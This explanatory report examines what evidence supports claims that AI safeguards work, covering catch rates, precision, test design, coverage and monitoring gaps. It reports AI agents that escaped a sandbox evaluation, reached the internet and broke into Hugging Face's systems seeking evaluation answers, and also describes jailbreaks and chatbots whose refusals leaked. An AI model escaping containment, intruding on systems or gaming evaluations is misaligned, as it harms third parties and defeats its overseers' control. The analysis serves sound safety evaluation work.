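# Evidence standards for claims that an AI safety mechanism works

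## What does it mean to say that an AI safeguard works?

An AI safeguard is any mechanism meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually run several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, monitor it as it carries out tasks, and have people review doubtful cases. The harms include scams, images of child abuse, help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it.

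Decisions about releasing new models now depend on these mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Once a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of serious harm, the argument for releasing it rests on the safeguards, so it matters a good deal what the developer means by saying that they work.

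### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several ways to do this. A developer can train the model on examples of refusals, or have people rate its answers and train it to give the kind they prefer. The Forum calls it an open question whether such methods are reliable.

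A classifier is a program outside the model that scores a text or image and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. Classifiers usually check the user's input, the model's output, or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for an image generator, describes an input check that blocks generation if the user's text or images break the rules, and an output check that inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. The output check can catch a harmful result from an innocent-looking request. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI also compares images with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company runs a classifier alongside this method to look for new material, since fingerprints match only material that somebody has already identified.

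AI agents are harder to monitor. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code, and each step may look harmless even when the sequence is harmful. The harm may come from the user, from an outsider who has hijacked the agent by planting instructions in something it reads, or from the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic: probes that read the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

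Human review is for cases that need judgement or where a mistake would be serious. But it is slow. Bengio and colleagues point out that people cannot check every decision in a chat service with millions of users, and that reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much.

Some safeguards block harm, while others only detect it afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's "self-assessment", in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. A flag can lead a reviewer to a misuser, but only after the misuser has received the answer. Developers use several safeguards together, so a claim about one of them is not a claim about the whole set.

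### Five claims in one phrase

"The safeguard works" can mean any of the following:

1. The safeguard is running.
2. It catches known cases at a stated rate.
3. It withstands people who try to defeat it.
4. It keeps doing so in use.
5. It reduces harm.

An imaginary developer has a filter to block requests for help with chemical weapons. At launch, engineers confirm that the filter is running by checking that messages pass through it and that it blocks a test message. But when chemists test it with 1,000 harmful requests, it stops only 400. The engineers retrain it until it stops 950, so it now catches known cases at a stated rate of 95%. The company then hires testers to get past the filter, and within a week they have answers to most of their questions. After repairs, a new team tries for a month and fails, so the developer can fairly say that the filter withstands attack. Three months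 after launch, a new trick spreads online, and the filter, which nobody has updated, lets half of the harmful requests through. Even if no such trick appeared and the filter worked as intended for a year, harm might not fall, because the people it turned away could have got the same help from another company's unfiltered model.

Most of these gaps have real-world examples. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run for eleven months on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules. Anthropic warned in a May 2025 report on its deployment safeguards that their overall effectiveness "may shift dynamically"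 as attackers and defenders adapt. For the same reason, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, advises developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to reassess their safeguards regularly.

Evidence that a safeguard reduces harm is the hardest to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attempts part of this. Its investigators try to judge how much more harm an attacker did with AI than the same attacker would have done without it, looking at speed, scale and depth. Measuring how much harm the safeguard prevented would also require knowing what the attacker would have done without the safeguard, which no log records.

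The five claims also don't strictly build on one another. A filter with a mediocre catch rate may still reduce harm if every catch leads to a closed account. If a filter catches half of harmful requests, and each request has an independent chance of being caught, someone who sends ten has only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping every time. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who has found a reliable way past the filter, because the chances are no longer independent.

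### Counting verdicts

Of the five claims, only the one about known cases comes with numbers, and they are easy to misread. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Every conversation falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
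| Flagged | 95 (caught) | 9,999 (false alarms) | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 (missed) | 989,901 (rightly passed) | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The catch rate, which computer scientists call recall and doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard flags, or 95 out of 100 in this example. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any filtering, here 0.01%. All four figures depend on a judgement about which conversations are harmful. That judgement, whether it comes from experts or a stronger classifier, is called the reference standard.

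So a filter that sounds excellent produces about 105 false alarms for every real catch. The formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict an AI system's misconduct, uses for this purpose shows why. With base rate $p$, catch rate $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, harmless traffic so outnumbers harmful traffic that false flags can outnumber correct ones even at a low false-positive rate. This filter's false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of its flags to be correct. Doctors have known about this problem for decades from screening for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to scores that predict violent crime.

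A test set can hide this. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same filter will flag 950 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. The precision differs only because the mix of conversations has changed. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also a poor guide. In the million conversations, the filter's accuracy is 99.0%, while a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

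Measurements on real detectors show the same sharp drop in precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that look for agents under an attacker's control. One of them ranked an attacked run above a harmless one in about 88% of random pairings. But when 2% of runs were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks, so a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless runs.

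Zhang and colleagues report figures close to those of the worked example. Self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 78 catches and about 10,000 false alarms, though the real ratio depends on Anthropic's traffic. The 78% is measured against the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Still, they write that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst.

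How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter blocks flagged conversations, it stops nearly 10,000 harmless ones. If it sends them to staff, one person would need about 840 hours to read all 10,094 at five minutes each. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes a further risk, alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to overlook the true ones. A second automatic check is often cheaper than staff review. If another classifier with the same two rates examined only the flagged conversations, about 90 true catches and 100 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 47%. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic for systems trained on similar data.

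Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that a stricter setting reduced the false-positive rate of the filter in the example to 0.1% and its catch rate to 80%. Staff would then find 80 harmful conversations among about 1,080 flags, a precision of 7.4%, and miss 20 instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed conversation does. The actual catch rate can also differ from the one the threshold was set to achieve. Another detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* had a threshold set for a catch rate of 80% but reached 68% in the test.

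A better classifier can ease the trade-off. OpenAI released a new one for CSAM in November 2026 and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would about double the precision at the same catch rate. Early users reported results that are easy to confuse because they use different measures. Reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a precision. Another company found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a catch rate, so the two percentages cannot be compared.

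The figures so far assume that the safeguard examines all relevant traffic. Coverage is the share it actually examines. If the filter in the example examines only 80% of conversations, and harm is spread evenly, it examines 80 of the 100 harmful ones and catches 95% of those. The overall catch rate is then 76%, although every test of the filter itself still gives 95%. Precision doesn't change either, because false alarms fall in the same proportion as catches. But harm may not be spread evenly. If misusers learn which route goes unexamined, they will use it, and the overall catch rate will fall further.

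An overall rate is also an average, so it can hide a group for which the safeguard does badly. OpenAI published results for its new classifier by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The paper praises the company for disclosing the gap. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs do better.

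### Why the wording matters

*How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter*, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, bases the figure in its title on a test in which the filter correctly handled all 940 queries. The filter's makers took these queries from ToxiGen, a public collection of statements for testing how well software detects toxic language. This is a fair result about known cases, though a perfect score on 940 queries still leaves room for a small failure rate. It does not measure performance against people who try to get past the filter, because the collection existed before the test and nobody had adapted its statements to this filter. A customer who reads only the headline could easily take it as a promise about all five claims.

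People who rely on a safeguard need the missing details to make decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues note that organisations use performance figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review. Without these figures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, teams set thresholds wrongly, put reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes abandon the tool. Chatbot users also have an interest in these details, because both false alarms and misses affect them.

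Regulators have trouble comparing companies' claims about safeguards because one company's "95%" may be a catch rate on a test set and another's may be precision on live traffic. Both figures may also exclude traffic that the safeguard never examined. Bengio and colleagues find that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that policymakers have little access to information on how well these measures work. The AI Security Institute advises developers to start by stating what the safeguard must prevent, and preferably also which kinds of attacker they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. A regulator can test a claim in that form, but not a claim of "robust protections".

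The wording of a safety claim directly affects a developer's decision to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common rule in companies' risk policies that a developer must deploy additional safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. The claim the developer then has to establish depends on the harm. If the harm is accidental, such as a user stumbling on dangerous medical advice, a good catch rate on known cases and proof that the filter is running may be most of the evidence needed. A catch rate alone is much too little evidence to approve a release when the concern is someone who wants a weapon, because that person will rephrase requests, retry and look for routes the developer hasn't examined.

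## What does a passing unit test prove?

The weakest of the five claims is that the safeguard is running, and engineers usually check it with the same tests they use for other software. These tests are quick and easy to run, and a developer who skips them may not notice for months that a filter is off. But people can easily mistake a long list of passes for evidence that the safeguard catches most harm.

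### Unit, integration and regression tests

A unit test checks one component. An engineer chooses an input and writes down the correct response in advance, and the test passes if the component gives that response. Suppose the imaginary developer's chemical-weapons filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. One unit test might check that the blocking code blocks a message when given a score of 0.81. Another might check that it lets the message through when given 0.79. A third might check that the classifier gives a blatant request for a nerve agent a score above 0.80.

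An integration test checks that the components work together. The engineer sends the same blatant request through the actual product, and the test passes only if the user sees a refusal, the log records the event and the case reaches the reviewers' queue. Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. If a new version of the classifier reports scores from 0 to 100 while the blocking code still uses a threshold set for scores from 0 to 1, the filter will block almost everything. If the classifier labels a case "chemical" but the alert program searches for "chem", the filter will block the request but reviewers won't be alerted.

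A regression test reruns a case that once failed after each change, to check that the failure has not returned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how such tests can arise. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access. OpenAI also tests its internal monitoring on recorded incidents, and separately audits live traffic to estimate what the monitoring misses. Regression tests are good at keeping known failures from returning, but OpenAI's tests did not cover the long-task failures when they first happened, and may not cover the next new failures either.

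One run of a test is usually enough for ordinary code. But AI models can answer the same input differently each time, so a model that complies with a forbidden request one time in ten will pass a single-run test 90% of the time. Twenty runs would catch at least one failure with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A test result for a model therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of runs and the number of bad answers that count as a fail.

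The definition of a pass can also be too lenient. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test of five chatbots by NPR, the American public broadcaster. All five declined to recommend candidates when first asked, so a unit test that checked only the first reply for a refusal would have passed them all. Within two or three prompts, four of the five gave some users lists of candidates to consider. A researcher who reviewed the transcripts said his team calls such answers "leaky refusals".

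Even a large set of well-designed unit tests does not measure a filter's catch rate. Engineers choose the inputs, and they normally keep repairing the filter until every test passes. A released filter that passes 500 out of 500 tests may therefore be good or bad. The imaginary filter could have passed all its unit tests and still stopped only 400 of the chemists' 1,000 requests. To measure a catch rate, testers need a representative sample of the harmful requests of interest, and the engineers must not have tuned the filter on it.

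### The EICAR test file

The EICAR file is a harmless 68-byte file that most antivirus products detect, by agreement, as if it were a virus. It is not meant to measure a product's quality. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European research body that helped to develop the file, explains that it lets people test antivirus software without a real virus. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), from a standards body for security testing, says the file's purpose is to check that security software is installed and active.

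AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* is a web page that starts downloading the file as soon as a browser opens the page. The security product passes if it stops the download. If the whole file arrives, the product is wrongly configured or does not follow industry practice. Microsoft also recommends that customers use the file to check that a device reports to its security service. This use is an integration test, because a detection on the device has to produce an alert elsewhere.

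A program that recognised the EICAR file and no real virus at all would pass. So would a program that caught 99% of real viruses. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little the pass says about quality:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{poor} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{poor})}$$

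If good and poor products are equally likely to pass, the last fraction is 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds that the product is good. If we instead compare a product that is switched on with one that is switched off, the fraction is very large, because a product that is off almost never passes. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the product is on.

According to MakeUseOf, the security software maker Malwarebytes likewise said in 2016 that detecting the file shows only that a product can match a known pattern. Malwarebytes' own product does not always flag the file, although MakeUseOf considers the product reliable. A missed detection is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that a product is bad. The industry measures catch rates with separate comparative tests.

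An AI developer can copy the idea by choosing a harmless message that its filter must block and sending it through every product once an hour. If Anthropic had done this on its contractor platforms, it would probably have noticed within a day that its filters were not running there, rather than after eleven months. The test message has to reach the classifier. If engineers add a rule that blocks the message before the classifier sees it, the hourly test will keep passing even when the classifier is down.

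### Breaking the safeguard on purpose

Tests can have faults of their own. Mutation testing looks for these faults by deliberately damaging the safeguard and checking whether any test fails. Engineers make one small change to each of many copies of the program, then run the full set of tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of changed copies that fail at least one test.

Suppose the imaginary developer has 20 tests. Each sends a blatant request for chemical-weapons help through the website and expects a block.

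| Deliberate change | Result of the 20 tests | Test that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Filter switched off | Fail | The existing ones |
| Filter blocks every message | Pass | Harmless messages that must get through |
| Threshold raised from 0.80 to 0.95 | Pass | Requests that score between 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Filter skips the phone app | Pass | The same requests sent through the app |
| Alerts to reviewers switched off | Pass | A check that the alert arrives |

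The tests detect one of the five changes, a mutation score of 20%. With the additions in the last column, they would detect all five. This would make the tests much better without improving the filter. A filter that catches 40% of harmful requests can have tests with a perfect mutation score.

Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If engineers plant ten faults in a program and testers find eight of them along with 20 real ones, the testers seem to find about 80% of the faults. That would mean the program had about 25 real faults and about five are left. This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier to find, because the engineers who plant them tend to think of the same mistakes as the testers. If so, more than five real faults remain.

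Fault injection is a related method in which engineers leave the safeguard alone and break something it depends on, such as by disconnecting its database or making the model behind it stop responding. A safeguard fails open if traffic then continues unexamined, and fails closed if traffic stops. Engineers should choose between the two in advance, but in many systems the result depends on how somebody happened to write the error handling.

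Neither choice is always right. If the service in the earlier example handles its million conversations evenly over a day, about 10,400 fall within a 15-minute outage, and on average one of them is harmful. Failing closed would turn away thousands of people to stop that one conversation. That is hard to justify for a shopping assistant, but it may be worth it for a service that answers advanced questions about viruses. The average is a poor guide if the outage lasts for weeks or if misusers learn of it. Intermediate options include switching to a simpler filter or refusing only the riskiest subjects. An agent can usually wait until its monitor is back, which delays its work but turns nobody away.

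People can fail open too, because an alert that nobody acts on has the same effect as no alert. OpenAI changed its rules after an incident in July 2026. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Both measures make the human part of the system fail closed. A developer can test them by sending a realistic alert at night and timing the response.

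The most troublesome failures are silent. A monitor that has failed open produces no flags, but a working monitor also produces none on a day without harm. Engineers can tell the two apart by planting known test cases in live traffic. If the monitor normally flags 98 of 100 planted cases a day and then flags none one day, something has broken. The 98% doesn't estimate how much real harm the monitor catches, because the engineers wrote the test cases.

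### What the safeguard never examines

All of these tests can pass while much of the traffic bypasses the safeguard. A developer needs separate evidence of coverage, and can gather it by comparing the number of requests the model handled on each route with the number of verdicts the safeguard recorded there. This comparison misses any route the developer hasn't listed. Listing them all is the hard part, because routes differ by deployment (public products or internal use), by interface (a website, an app or a direct connection for programmers) and by stage (training, evaluation or release).

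Developers may have good reasons to use different safeguards at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. When safeguards differ in this way, a coverage figure for one stage is not evidence of coverage at the others.

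In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents and 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from its strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The scopes differ, so these numbers do not show that coverage fell after March. The review behind METR's estimates covers only the system as it stood on and before 21 July, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). The monitor may also have examined less traffic than was eligible.

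Accounts of monitoring during training are harder to reconcile. Constantin reports that at the start of the review the monitor did not cover reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI wrote in August that before the July incident it had been monitoring many such runs of its most advanced models. They may be describing different monitors, so anyone reporting a coverage figure should specify both the monitor and the traffic.

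### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident happened outside the traffic that OpenAI's March figure covered. OpenAI was testing, in a sandbox, how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the evaluation.

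OpenAI had deliberately left out the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That is a sensible reason to remove a blocking filter, but it applies much less to a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff, since such a monitor need not affect the score. OpenAI had such monitors, but they did not run on these evaluations. The company says it had focused them on internal coding rather than research.

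OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about, so no test for known weaknesses could have covered them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's network security tools raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A test of the alert system would have passed that day, because the alert fired and people investigated it, but the failure came afterward, in the decision about what to do.

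OpenAI has since run its safeguards on records of the incident, and says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the missing coverage mattered. But OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve the monitors' catch rate for this kind of behaviour, so the result is in effect a passed regression test, and is weaker evidence about how well the monitors would do against something new.

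OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work as intended.

### The voting questions

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could establish afterwards which safeguards had been off. In another case from 2026, the two sides disagree about whether missing safeguards explain the result. On behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's November 2026 report, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the share was about one in three.

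Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the direct connection that programmers use. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's responses through the API and on the web and found them similar.

If that comparison is sound, Anthropic's explanation does not account for much of the error rate. Either the same safeguards were active on both interfaces, or the ones missing from the API made little difference to these answers. But the comparison was internal, and how much it shows depends on how many questions it included and how similar two answers had to be to count as comparable. Anthropic's use of "may" also leaves open which safeguards were missing, if any. A published list of the safeguards active on each interface would settle that part of the dispute and help companies that build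 products on the API know which protections they have to add.

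## How is a catch rate measured before release?

Once a developer knows that a filter is running, and on which traffic, it can measure how much harm the filter catches. The developer defines the harm, collects harmful and harmless cases, labels them, keeps them out of training, fixes the threshold, scores the filter and reports both error rates. The final counting is easy, and misleading catch rates mostly come from earlier decisions.

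### Choosing the cases

The imaginary developer of the chemical-weapons filter has to decide what counts as a request for help with a chemical weapon. A question about the history of nerve gas probably doesn't count and a question about making it does, but many requests fall in between. If the chemists classify those requests after seeing the results, they can turn a miss into a correct pass by deciding that the request was harmless. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published by the testing vendor Scale AI, recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. On its 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. That gap is too large for any reasonable change of definition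 to close, but such a change could easily reverse the order of two models at 1% and 2%.

The test cases can come from real traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which concerns a guardrail (a filter around a model) in commercial use, draws its cases from real traffic and adds a few harmless ones where the traffic contains too few. Real traffic includes the messy messages that real users send, but somebody has to find the harmful conversations in it. If a developer finds them with its existing filter, the test set will contain only harm that the filter already catches.

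The alternative is to have a model write the cases. This is cheap, but the cases are often too easy to classify because it is obvious which requests are harmful. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations on synthetic exchanges. It flagged none of the harmless ones and caught almost 95% of the harmful ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Those figures are consistent only if well over half of the exchanges were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare. Anthropic takes the lack of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not interfere with teaching, medicine and research. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the harmless exchanges resemble the hard-to-classify questions that students and doctors ask.

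Test sets also become too easy over time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 100% for avoiding unsafe answers about non-violent crime on an older set of requests. It scored 69.2% on a newer set with longer, more realistic conversations. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results from the older set because its recent models had nearly perfect scores on it. OpenAI made the newer cases hard on purpose, so 69.2% is not an estimate of performance in ordinary use either.

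Harmless test cases matter as much as harmful ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 openly released guardrails on 19 groups of benchmarks, and seven of the groups contain no harmless cases. A program that blocked everything would score 100% on those seven. Results on harmless cases alone can also mislead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the LlamaGuard models let through 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

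The harmless cases should also resemble the harmful ones in style. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the research centre CeSIA, tested commercial and open-source filters on harmful and harmless requests, both with and without a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals). Some filters flagged everything that contained a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed harmful questions that didn't contain one. These filters would have scored very well on a test that compared harmful jailbreaks with ordinary harmless questions.

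### Labels and leaks

Somebody then has to decide which cases are truly harmful. When two experts label the same cases, the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for 145 newly written prompts, 135 of them harmful. If the experts were choosing only between "refuse" and "allow", that means they disagreed on about two prompts. This is very good agreement, although experts with the same training can also make the same mistake.

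*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a set of filters for AI agents with its own benchmark, uses seven AI models instead of experts to label its cases. A case is labeled risky if at least four models call it risky and harmless if at least four call it harmless. The rest are discarded as ambiguous. A 4–3 vote therefore counts the same as a unanimous one. Discarding the ambiguous cases makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because filters tend to fail on borderline requests.

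Wrong labels also limit what the test can measure. If 10 of 1,000 supposedly harmless cases are really harmful, a perfect filter will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

A catch rate can also mislead if the classifier was trained on the test cases or close copies of them, because it can score well by memorizing them. SingGuard-NSFA's developers wrote the test cases from different templates than the training cases and removed any that nearly duplicated a training case. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers went further with one test set, which they did not run until the released model was final.

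That last precaution matters because a test set can leak even if nobody trains on it. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 harmful cases. If every version truly catches 90% of such cases and the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will typically score about 95% by luck. Engineers who release that version and publish its score will overstate its catch rate by about five points, perhaps without realizing it.

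### Thresholds and scores

Engineers normally choose the threshold using a separate set of cases, called a validation set, and keep it fixed during the final test. Anthropic describes the choice as a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks detectors by their best scores across many thresholds tried on the test set. Those scores show what a detector could do with the ideal threshold, but a customer has to choose one without knowing the correct labels.

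The score in that ranking is F1, which combines precision and catch rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}$$

Many guardrail papers use F1 as their main result. *CHILLGuard* (2026) prefers it to accuracy, and *TRACE* (2026) calls it a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. But F1 depends on precision, so it changes with the mix of harmful and harmless cases. The filter in the earlier million-conversation example has an F1 of 1.9% on that traffic, but 97% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. A program that flags everything would have an F1 of 67% on that balanced set. Readers can work out the precision for their own traffic if they know both error rates, but not from F1 alone.

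The rule for counting a correct answer can affect a score as much as the quality of the filter does. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which labels text according to a policy the customer supplies, had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets. It scored 46.3% on an internal test because OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under several policies at once. If a classifier were right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The 46.3% score could therefore come from a fairly good classifier, and it is not a catch rate.

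An overall catch rate also needs a breakdown by type of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrails' performance varied widely between risk categories. The guardrails also had much higher precision than catch rates in every field it tested, so a flag was more reliable than the absence of one.

### Results on new data

Published studies suggest that scores on familiar benchmarks do not reliably predict scores on other prompts. Young tested ten publicly available guardrails on prompts from published collections and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point drop.

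Young suspects that the published prompts were in the training data. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts also differed in style, presenting a harmful request as academic research or corporate work, which may be harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new prompts written in the old style. Under either explanation, a customer could not have predicted the 33.8% on new prompts from the 91.0% on published ones.

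GuardNet reports an even steeper fall. A widely used detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but zero on 200 unseen examples. GuardNet treats this as evidence of memorisation. Another possible reason is that the unseen set, JBB-Behaviors, consists of harmful and harmless requests, while protectai-v2 may have learned to detect wording used to trick models rather than harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found this pattern in LLM Guard, a ProtectAI product, which caught none of the plainly worded prompts in some highly dangerous categories. A detector with this weakness may still be useful for the narrow job it was built for, but it won't stop all the misuse a customer might expect it to.

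None of the specialised filters that CeSIA tested in early 2025 caught more than 80% of cases in every category. General-purpose models did better than these filters when the testers asked them whether a prompt was harmful. The products have changed since then, and CeSIA had no access to the filters that large AI companies use internally, so the study left them out. CeSIA keeps most of its test prompts private, partly so that filter makers cannot tune their products to them.

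### When a stronger AI system supplies the answers

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use a stronger AI system's labels as the reference standard. Zhang and colleagues did this in Anthropic's October 2026 study of self-assessment, Claude's check on its own conversations, so the 78% they report measures agreement between two AI systems. Converting that figure into a catch rate would require knowing how much harm the stronger system misses.

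Take 1,000 conversations that are truly harmful, and assume that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch some of the other 200, anywhere from none to all of them. The true catch rate is then somewhere between 62% and 82%. If the stronger classifier finds only 500 of the 1,000, the range widens to between 39% and 89%. In general, if the stronger classifier finds a share $s$ of the real harm,

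$$0.78s \;\le\; \text{true catch rate} \;\le\; 0.78s + (1 - s)$$

The published percentages give no value for $s$.

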